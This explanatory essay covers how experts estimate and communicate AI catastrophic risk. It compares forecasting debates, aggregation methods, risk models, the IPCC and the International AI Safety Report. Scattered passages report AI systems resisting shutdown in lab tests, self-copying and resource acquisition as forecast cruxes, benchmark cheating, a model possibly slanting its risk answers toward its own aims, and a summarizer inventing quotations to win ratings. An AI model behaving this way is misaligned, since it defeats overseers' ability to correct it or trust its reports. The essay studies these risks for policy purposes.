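One possible explanation was that the participants had not argued for long enough about AI in particular. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes an eight-week structured debate that the institute held in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential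 catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so short-run evidence explained little of the disagreement.

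The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed mostly because they held different long-run views of how the world works. The sceptics expected that change would be slow and that people would respond to danger, while the worried group thought AI could outpace those responses within decades. The debate had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is, but it makes a simple misunderstanding an unlikely cause of the dispute.

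### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of the slower view comes from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that better AI affects society only through a long chain of causes. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so companies, institutions and governments have many opportunities to influence the result. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

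Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. They compare AI to cars and social media, whose social effects surprised people, and they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb and respond to unforeseen harms.

Their view belongs on the long-run side of the debate because it does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They apply the same reasoning even to AI that can improve itself, so a high test score would not refute them, but evidence about deployment could. If hospitals, banks and armies gave AI systems wide powers within months of each release, with little testing or supervision, the causal chain would seem shorter than they claim.

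Despite the disagreement, Narayanan co-wrote the first LEAP paper with researchers who hold quite different views about AI.

### Were the forecasts of AI progress right?

Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought that anyone who took the leaders' promises of "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

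The most striking error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a newer edition of the AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, according to Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. The median LEAP expert was much closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

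The median LEAP expert expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Part of that gap arose because Epoch AI corrected the test after the panel's forecast, which raised all scores. The forecasters were still too cautious. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but a model had already passed 50% on the uncorrected version in April.

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a separate set of predictions with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on two tests of coding and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. This suggests informed people can predict the next year reasonably well even if they underestimate how quickly gains add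 up over several years.

Todd's comparison is informal, and many of its results are related because one improved model can exceed the forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue. Several misses in the same direction may therefore have a single cause. Still, forecasters with different backgrounds made similar mistakes, so governments should expect the next forecasts to underestimate progress too.

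A good record of predicting AI capabilities does not show that a forecaster can predict catastrophes. A forecaster can predict a test score by extending a trend, then check the answer within a year. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judging who will use the capability, what they will attempt, whether defenders will stop them and how far the damage will spread. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting one.

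The record on social effects gives further reason for doubt, because in two cases accuracy about technical progress did not go with accuracy about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast what AI would be like in 2026. His technical predictions were very accurate, but he later conceded that his predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Todd, who badly underestimated progress in mathematics, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point.

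Faster progress should still affect estimates of risk. LEAP's figures put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Someone who accepts those figures and moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their overall estimate by 1.6 points, which is 20% of the difference. The size of the change depends on the two risk estimates, which capability scores cannot confirm.

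### Turning many answers into one

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The mean is 8.7%, but the median, or middle answer, is 1%.

The geometric mean of odds is a third method. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.333. The cube root of their product is about 0.015, which converts back to a probability of about 1.5%. The table shows what happens if one expert changes their mind.

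| The three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 0.15% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert, who contributes 96% of the total in the first row, though the figure alone doesn't show this. It barely changes if another expert answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, so it would be the same whether the most worried expert said 2% or 99%. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer, but a very small estimate can pull it down sharply, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

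The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on what their disagreement means. If each expert has an equal chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 8.7%. If the three experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, another method may be more sensible. The median is the natural choice for describing a typical expert. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, but use means where an expert divides 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

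All three methods also hide how much the experts disagree. Three experts who each said 1.5% would produce almost the same geometric mean as the first row, but a government would face a very different situation. In the 2023 survey, for example, the answers to one question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. A newspaper could report either number accurately, but readers would get quite different impressions depending on which it chose, so researchers should also publish the spread of the answers.

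### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will end humanity. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from physics, but there are no past cases or tested theory from which to calculate this probability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates personal judgements that look more precise because they are expressed as numbers.

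They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not solve the problem. A forecaster may be excellent at predicting elections and still estimate a 1% chance of a rare disaster when the true chance is 0.01%. Detecting that error would take hundreds of comparable cases. Another objection is political, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a stranger's intuition does not provide.

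One reply to people who refuse to put a number on a risk is that decisions about it still depend on a judgement of how likely it is. A minister who rejects a safety rule as too expensive has implicitly decided that the risk is below some level. Stating the probability lets others challenge it. Words such as "unlikely" are no safer than numbers, because readers interpret them differently unless a panel ties them to fixed ranges, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

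Some decisions also stay the same across a very wide range of risk estimates. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by a tenth. On average, it would prevent 80,000 deaths if the original risk were 0.1% and 20 million if it were 25%. A measure that places little burden on companies, such as requiring them to report serious incidents, would be worthwhile in both cases. A ban on all frontier development is harder to justify at the lower figure, because it would also give up large benefits.

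This reply could also justify precautions against imaginary dangers, because multiplying a huge loss by almost any invented probability gives an alarming result. The calculation is useful only if there are independent grounds for taking the danger seriously, such as the tests and incidents that scientists have documented.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a law should not take effect just because a panel's median has risen from 4% to 5%. Differences in wording changed answers in the 2023 survey by more than that. But governments can reasonably use the forecasts to compare scenarios, decide what to investigate and find policies that make sense to both optimists and pessimists. Incident reporting and emergency planning would also support the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

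### Estimating a harm step by step

Quantitative risk modelling can give people more to examine than a single probability, because analysts divide a possible harm into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. American nuclear regulators published the first large study of this kind in 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the failures that could lead to it.

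In an invented example, ten criminal groups a year attempt a four-step cyberattack. Each group has a 50% chance of completing each step, and a successful attack causes $100 million in damage. If the steps are independent, each attack has a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of success, and the expected damage is $62.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to only 60%, the chance of success rises to about 13% and the expected damage roughly doubles, to about $130 million a year.

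Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray and others developed in 2025. Experts estimate how a model's score on a hacking test would change the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step of an attack and the damage they cause. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage. A second method, by Jackson and others, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It is meant to show whether the danger has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment.

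The developers of the two methods helped organise a workshop with 22 specialists, and the paper by Jackson and colleagues lists the remaining problems. One is that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. In the invented example, if any group able to complete one step could complete all four, the chance of success would be 50% instead of 6.25%. Modelling these connections is difficult because their number grows quickly, with 45 possible pairs among just ten quantities.

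The inputs are also weak. A benchmark shows that an AI model can solve certain problems, but not how often criminals would succeed against real defenders. Experts have to use their judgement to estimate that, so their separate estimates retain some of the unreliability of a single overall estimate. Adding detail can make a risk model look more precise without improving it. Most risk models also describe only one moment, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

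Analysts cannot model every way a disaster could happen, so adding up the risks from the scenarios they have chosen may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough for comparing two safeguards, but a regulator that wants assurance of safety needs an upper bound.

Experts are scarce, so some teams have used AI models to simulate them. This is cheaper, and some simulated estimates closely match those of human experts. But a match does not show that an estimate is right, especially when the human experts disagree. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, and a model that recognises the purpose of the question might even shape its answer to suit its own aims.

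Validation is the hardest problem because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately. For example, a trial of novice hackers could check the estimated effect of AI on one step of an attack, as the laboratory trial checked forecasts about novice biologists.

They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a government can act on the ranking. If the ranking changes with the assumptions, analysts know which assumptions to investigate next.

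## The climate panel as a model for AI

Climate scientists have long compared independently built models, as Jackson and colleagues recommend for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own, brings the results together and tells governments what they show. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it has since published six full assessments. Governments drew on its assessments when negotiating the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. People who want a scientific body for AI often name the IPCC as their model, though they want to copy different parts of it.

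### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, which elect the scientists who lead each assessment and agree on its outline. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The leaders of each working group choose among the nominees and can add other experts whose work they know. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

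The lead authors base their first draft mainly on peer-reviewed research. Other experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. The authors revise the text, and then governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks. In each chapter, two to four review editors who did not write it check that the authors deal with the comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

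IPCC authors settle disagreements by discussion and don't vote on their findings. The IPCC's principles (2013) ask everyone to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If scientists still disagree, the report should describe their differing views.

Governments have the most influence over the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that ministers and journalists read, because their delegates must agree on every line. They accept the long chapters of each report as a balanced account without debating individual sentences.

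The authors' power in the final session is less clear. Bommasani writes that scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The written procedures require only that the lead authors "be consulted", so that the summary matches the chapters. They also allow the chapters to be changed to match the summary. Still, delegates would find it hard to defend a summary that the scientists had publicly rejected.

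Line-by-line approval gives the summary political weight, because a government cannot easily disown a sentence it has approved. It also gives governments a chance to weaken the text. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change, according to *Governmental approval*, a study from Cambridge University Press.

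### The 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The mistake became a scandal in early 2010, soon after someone leaked emails between prominent climate scientists. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) concluded that the process had been successful overall but had several weaknesses. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, more than the authors could answer carefully. The full panel made its major decisions once a year, too seldom to deal with a crisis. The three working groups had also described uncertainty in different ways. The group on the effects of climate change had expressed "high confidence" in some claims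 that had little evidence behind them and in others that were too vague to refute.

The IPCC accepted many of the recommendations. It set up an executive committee to act between annual meetings, limited its chair to one term and adopted a procedure for correcting errors. It rejected the idea of an elected executive director and kept an appointed head of staff.

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after its founding. An AI panel would need one from the start, because many leading experts work for AI companies or receive money from them.

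### Words for uncertainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the IPCC's new rules on uncertainty. IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. These two ratings determine their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence describes how well founded a finding is and is not a probability.

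If the authors know enough to estimate a probability, they can use one of these terms.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should have high or very high confidence before they use any of these likelihood terms. "Unlikely" therefore means that scientists have good grounds for putting the probability below about a third. The guidance also forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability.

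The IPCC's best-known finding shows how a panel can strengthen its wording as the evidence grows. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause, an additional term for probabilities above 95%. By 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", with no term for uncertainty.

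Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion. Fixed terms can still be misunderstood, and there is evidence that readers interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome would be.

### How would the climate panel rate loss of control?

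Suppose a panel assessing AI had to rate the claim that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2100, with catastrophic results.

They would probably rate the evidence as limited. Laboratory tests have shown AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and there are theoretical arguments that more capable systems could do worse. But nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind. Jackson and colleagues add that, unlike for cyberattacks, researchers have no standard list of the steps that would lead to one. The evidence supports taking the danger seriously but gives little indication of its probability.

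Agreement is low. After the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the two sides' median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 20% and 0.12%. Under the IPCC's guidance, a panel faced with such disagreement should write "limited evidence, low agreement", explain why, and give neither a level of confidence nor a likelihood term. Even if it rated the evidence as medium, it could hardly claim the high confidence that a likelihood term requires.

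Calling the catastrophe "unlikely" would hide from ministers how much the experts disagree. Authors could use the term under the guidance, which allows them to base probabilities on expert opinion, because both groups' estimates fall between 0% and 33%. But one group's estimate is more than 160 times the other's, and some of the experts put the chance at one in five. The experts' answers also rest on little data, and similar estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers shifted with the wording of the question.

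A risk can be high even if a report gives no likelihood term for it. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe effects, because decisions may depend on them. Authors can also break a broad claim into narrower ones and rate each separately. They might have fairly high confidence that some AI systems resist shutdown in laboratory tests, since other researchers can repeat many of the tests, but less confidence that the same systems would do so in ordinary use. Separate ratings would show a government what is known and which research is missing, which a single averaged probability would not.

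### Attempts to build a similar panel for AI

Canada and France made an early attempt to create such a panel for AI. In June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and that December they presented its mandate. They planned to model it on the IPCC, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. Under the mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments would write reports at the request of member countries, on subjects that could range from privacy to the future of work. The panel was also meant to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", a less neutral task than the IPCC's.

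The United States was the only member of the G7 group of rich democracies that did not back the plan. It joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The plan's name changed to the Global Partnership on AI because the Trump administration did not want to be associated with the climate panel.

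The partnership grew from 15 members to 29, but it never gained the authority its founders had hoped for. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the substantive work, so other members had little say. Contributions were mostly voluntary, and the unstable budget led to high staff turnover. The experts expected to recommend policies, but several governments wanted only practical tools from them. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined group. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is little compared with what AI companies spend, so the partnership failed mainly because of poor planning.

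In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, technology leaders made their own proposals. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could inspect the most powerful systems and check that they met safety standards. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, preferred the IPCC as a model. They called for an independent panel of experts to inform governments about what AI could do and predict how it would develop. This panel would have had no power of inspection, so it would have required much less of AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that AI's possible dangers had received more attention in international governance than its benefits, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits.

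The Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held a workshop in July 2024 that led to a more detailed plan. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically independent and politically accepted everywhere, so they proposed two reports. The United Nations would produce one every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. This report would cover AI's benefits as well as a wide range of risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems. The OECD, the network of AI safety institutes or the International Science Council, a non-governmental body, could host it.

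This division of labour makes sense because the two reports would have different purposes. Governments that help write a report are more likely to act on it, but their involvement takes time and may weaken the findings. The drawback is that if the reports disagreed, a government could cite whichever one suited it. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two groups share some advisers and staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow the independent report.

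In September 2024, the UN's own advisory body on AI recommended a single independent panel of experts in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which GZERO Media covered in *The UN unveils plan for AI*. The experts would serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with shorter quarterly digests and special reports when new dangers appeared. The panel would report much more often than the IPCC, and governments would not write the text. Later that month, UN members agreed to start a scientific panel on AI.

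### Could a conference do the job?

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to lead the search for consensus, and argues that the process must be open to experts and free from outside pressure. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and others could take part through its existing online system. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political. At the first summit, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the 2025 summit in Paris, her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

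He proposes starting with inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. For one year, the conference would also run a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence. The main programme would include a debate on a disputed question, and the organisers would poll researchers before and after the conference.

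Bommasani suggests two subjects. One is which tests of AI models are good enough to use in law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to use "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed on what these are. The other is how to decide which models a law should cover. A 2023 order by President Biden applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can measure this number reliably, but some researchers think it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

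Bommasani argues that AI researchers could reach consensus despite their disagreements, because climate scientists also disagreed fiercely and reached consensus only after sustained effort. People who disagree about which risks matter most may still agree on the need for better measurements, or on how to approach a question before they know the answer. For example, experts broadly agree that the danger of releasing a model openly depends on how much risk it adds to what already exists, though they disagree about how large that added risk is.

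This reply is convincing for the two subjects he chose, which are largely technical. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, where months of structured argument have barely changed anyone's mind. Bommasani acknowledges that a search for consensus can push extreme possibilities aside, and that AI experts disagree most about these possibilities.

He also expects many researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business. He answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and has often widened its scope. A more serious problem is that most machine-learning researchers know little about viruses or power grids, though they can judge whether a test is sound. NeurIPS would therefore be better at settling questions about measurement for a wider panel than at estimating the overall danger.

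### Speed, private data and the lack of a common unit

According to Pouget and colleagues, an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. The UN panel cites a pace at which the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued for five years, the length would grow by a factor of about 380 to 33,000. This is not a forecast, but it shows why a five-year-old assessment of AI would be useless as a guide to current systems. The IPCC's two main rounds of review alone take about four months, long enough for one doubling at the faster rate.

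The IPCC can also publish shorter technical papers, whose reviewers may have as little as four weeks. But these papers can use only material from existing assessments, so they cannot report new discoveries. An AI panel would need a quick way to add new evidence. Most participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt an update to a risk model even if none is scheduled. The same rule would suit an AI panel's reports.

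Access to data is harder to fix. Climate scientists in many countries measure temperatures, ice and greenhouse gases and publish most of the results, but AI companies keep many of their test results and usage data private. The IPCC's procedures allow authors to use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. An AI panel that followed this rule would have to ignore a company's confidential test, even if it was the best evidence available, but if the panel dropped the rule, readers would have to trust findings that independent experts had never checked.

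A partial solution would be to show confidential data to a small group of reviewers and publish only their conclusions. Participants in the workshop favoured this kind of tiered access. They also pointed to an American system in which airlines and crews report safety problems to NASA, a neutral party, because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. However, pilots who report a near miss help make every airline safer, while an AI company that reveals a dangerous ability may lose customers or face new restrictions. If sharing were voluntary, AI companies would probably withhold their most embarrassing results.

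The third difference is that climate researchers share a well-tested physical theory and common units. They know, for instance, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 3.7 additional watts of heat per square metre. They still disagree about how much warming this will eventually cause, and in 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. But they all express their answers in degrees, and new measurements can narrow the range.

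AI has no comparable theory connecting a model's size or training to the harm it could do, and no common unit of danger. METR's time horizon is one of the most useful measures of ability, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a longer horizon does not correspond to a known number of cyberattacks or deaths. AI scientists who agree on a test result can therefore still disagree completely about what it means for society.

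The climate panel also began without full agreement. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change* dates an extremely strong international consensus on human responsibility for warming to 2001, 13 years after the IPCC was founded. An AI panel might also build agreement over time, but the technology it studied would change completely in the meantime. The panel could make faster progress by first agreeing on what to measure.

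### Did consensus make the climate panel too cautious?

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a central body that compares many independent risk models, but they criticized the IPCC's need for consensus, which they said had made it vulnerable to governments that preferred low estimates of risk. By their account, IPCC reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. They expect an AI panel to face similar pressure, because AI companies and their host countries have strong reasons to play down the dangers.

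Sea level is the best-known example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would begin to flow much faster, because scientists could not yet estimate the effect. That year, Michael Oppenheimer and other climate researchers argued that the panel's focus on consensus had led it to neglect such extreme outcomes. The report disclosed the omission, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

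Defenders of the panel can point out that its rules do not require unanimity. In slides published by ENSSER (2025), a network of European scientists, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, stressed that "consensus may not always be possible" and cited the rule that authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. That rule is reassuring for the long chapters, but less so for the summary, where space is short and governments debate every line.

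The record on temperature is also better than the criticism suggests. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007, including some from the IPCC. Fourteen matched later observations once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. The panel's mistakes have not all been in the same direction, either. The Himalayan error exaggerated the danger, and critics told the InterAcademy Council's reviewers that the summary on the effects of climate change overemphasized the negative ones.

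The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism, that the IPCC has been reliable where scientists had good models and data but too cautious about some severe outcomes they could not quantify. This would be a bigger weakness in an AI panel, because so many of the feared outcomes are of that kind. An AI panel could reduce the problem by collecting each member's private estimate before the discussion, as the IPCC's guidance suggests, and publishing the full range of estimates. It could also give severe but poorly understood outcomes their own chapter and let scientists summarize it without government approval.

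## The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, but they cannot edit it as they can the climate panel's summaries. The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support it. An interim version then came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit.

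The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and still helps to run it. Of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The report cites the UK institute's test results, so the institute helps to staff an assessment that covers its own research.

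### Who has the last word

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the report. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His writing team has more than 30 members. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by countries and international organisations. Senior advisers also read the draft, and the 24 in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Eighteen companies and about 30 civil-society groups also sent comments.

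If reviewers disagree, the writers decide. Bengio and colleagues say that they use comments "where appropriate" and that Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback. OpenAI can object to a paragraph about its models, or a government to one about its economy, but neither can block it. Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that the British government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him.

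This arrangement makes it harder for governments to weaken the findings, but readers have to place more trust in the writers. The climate panel publishes its drafts and the comments on them. Bengio and colleagues do not mention doing this, so outsiders cannot tell which objections the writers rejected. One safeguard is that the contributors disagree with each other. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, helped write both editions, and Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, advised on both.

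The writers also decide which sources are good enough, because much AI research appears without peer review. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues looked for originality, influence, openness about methods, and fair treatment of earlier research and possible objections. Judging research by its influence favours well-known groups, since a new result has had little time to influence anyone. Company documents can qualify too, and the writers put an asterisk on references that come wholly or largely from AI companies. The asterisk is a useful warning, though it doesn't show whether the company's result is right.

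### What changed between the editions

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence considered | Early December 2024 | November 2025 |
| Contributing experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries that nominated panel members | 30 | 29 |
| Length | Nearly 300 pages | About 220 pages |
| Risks with their own section | 13 | 8 |

The 2026 report dropped its sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration, and the gap between countries that can afford AI research and those that cannot. It added one on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to emerging risks because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the UN panel would cover broader concerns.

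This division of labour is sensible, but some of the omitted subjects matter a great deal to poorer countries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, which hosted the Delhi summit, called fair access to computing power and data essential in his foreword to the 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition is also more specific about future AI progress. The 2025 edition said that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, which is hard for governments to plan for. The 2026 edition adds forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

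The 2025 edition was out of date before it appeared, because OpenAI released early results for its o3 model after the writers stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to remember that AI had improved since the team wrote the risk assessments.

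The team added two shorter reports, called Key Updates, because the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*). The first, published in October 2025, covered new training techniques that let AI systems reason step by step and work alone for longer, and what this meant for biological risk, cybersecurity and human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards. Bengio reported better methods for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but said it was often uncertain how well such measures prevented harm.

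No further update seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the newest evidence in the series is about a year old. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's time horizon estimates have risen sharply since then, although the latest estimate is not robust. A minister who relies on the February edition will therefore underestimate what current agents can do.

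### The missing American signature

The United States' panel member for the 2025 edition was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the writers finished collecting evidence while Joe Biden was still president. The 2026 edition lists the same nominating countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision.

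The reason is therefore uncertain, but a general retreat from international agreements is more likely than a dispute over the science. In September 2025, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI during a UN Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In January 2026, a month before the report appeared, the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

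The loss of US government support is more political than scientific. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped write the report, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. A nomination also commits a government to little, since the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. But the US government has the most power over the companies that build frontier models, because most of them are American, and it no longer supports the shared account of those models' risks.

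### Loss of control in both editions

Loss of control is a good test of how the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement. The report reserves the term for cases in which people have no clear way to regain control, or could do so only at extreme cost. The possible outcomes include human extinction, but the 2025 report notes that they need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

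The 2025 International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, and the 2026 edition concluded that current systems still lacked them.

The International AI Safety Report presents the likelihood of future loss of control as disputed. The 2025 edition describes three views about the next several years: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it could be so severe. The 2026 edition gives no time frame and describes only two views. Some experts find loss of control implausible, and others find it likely enough to deserve attention. It does not explain why it no longer lists the view that loss of control is likely. Neither edition gives a probability or the number of experts who hold each view.

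The evidence changed more than the descriptions of expert opinion. In 2025 the report relied partly on small experiments that showed how training can go wrong. In one, researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin in a video game, where the coin at first always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. In another, people with little time rated a system's summaries, and the system learned to write convincing summaries with invented quotations.

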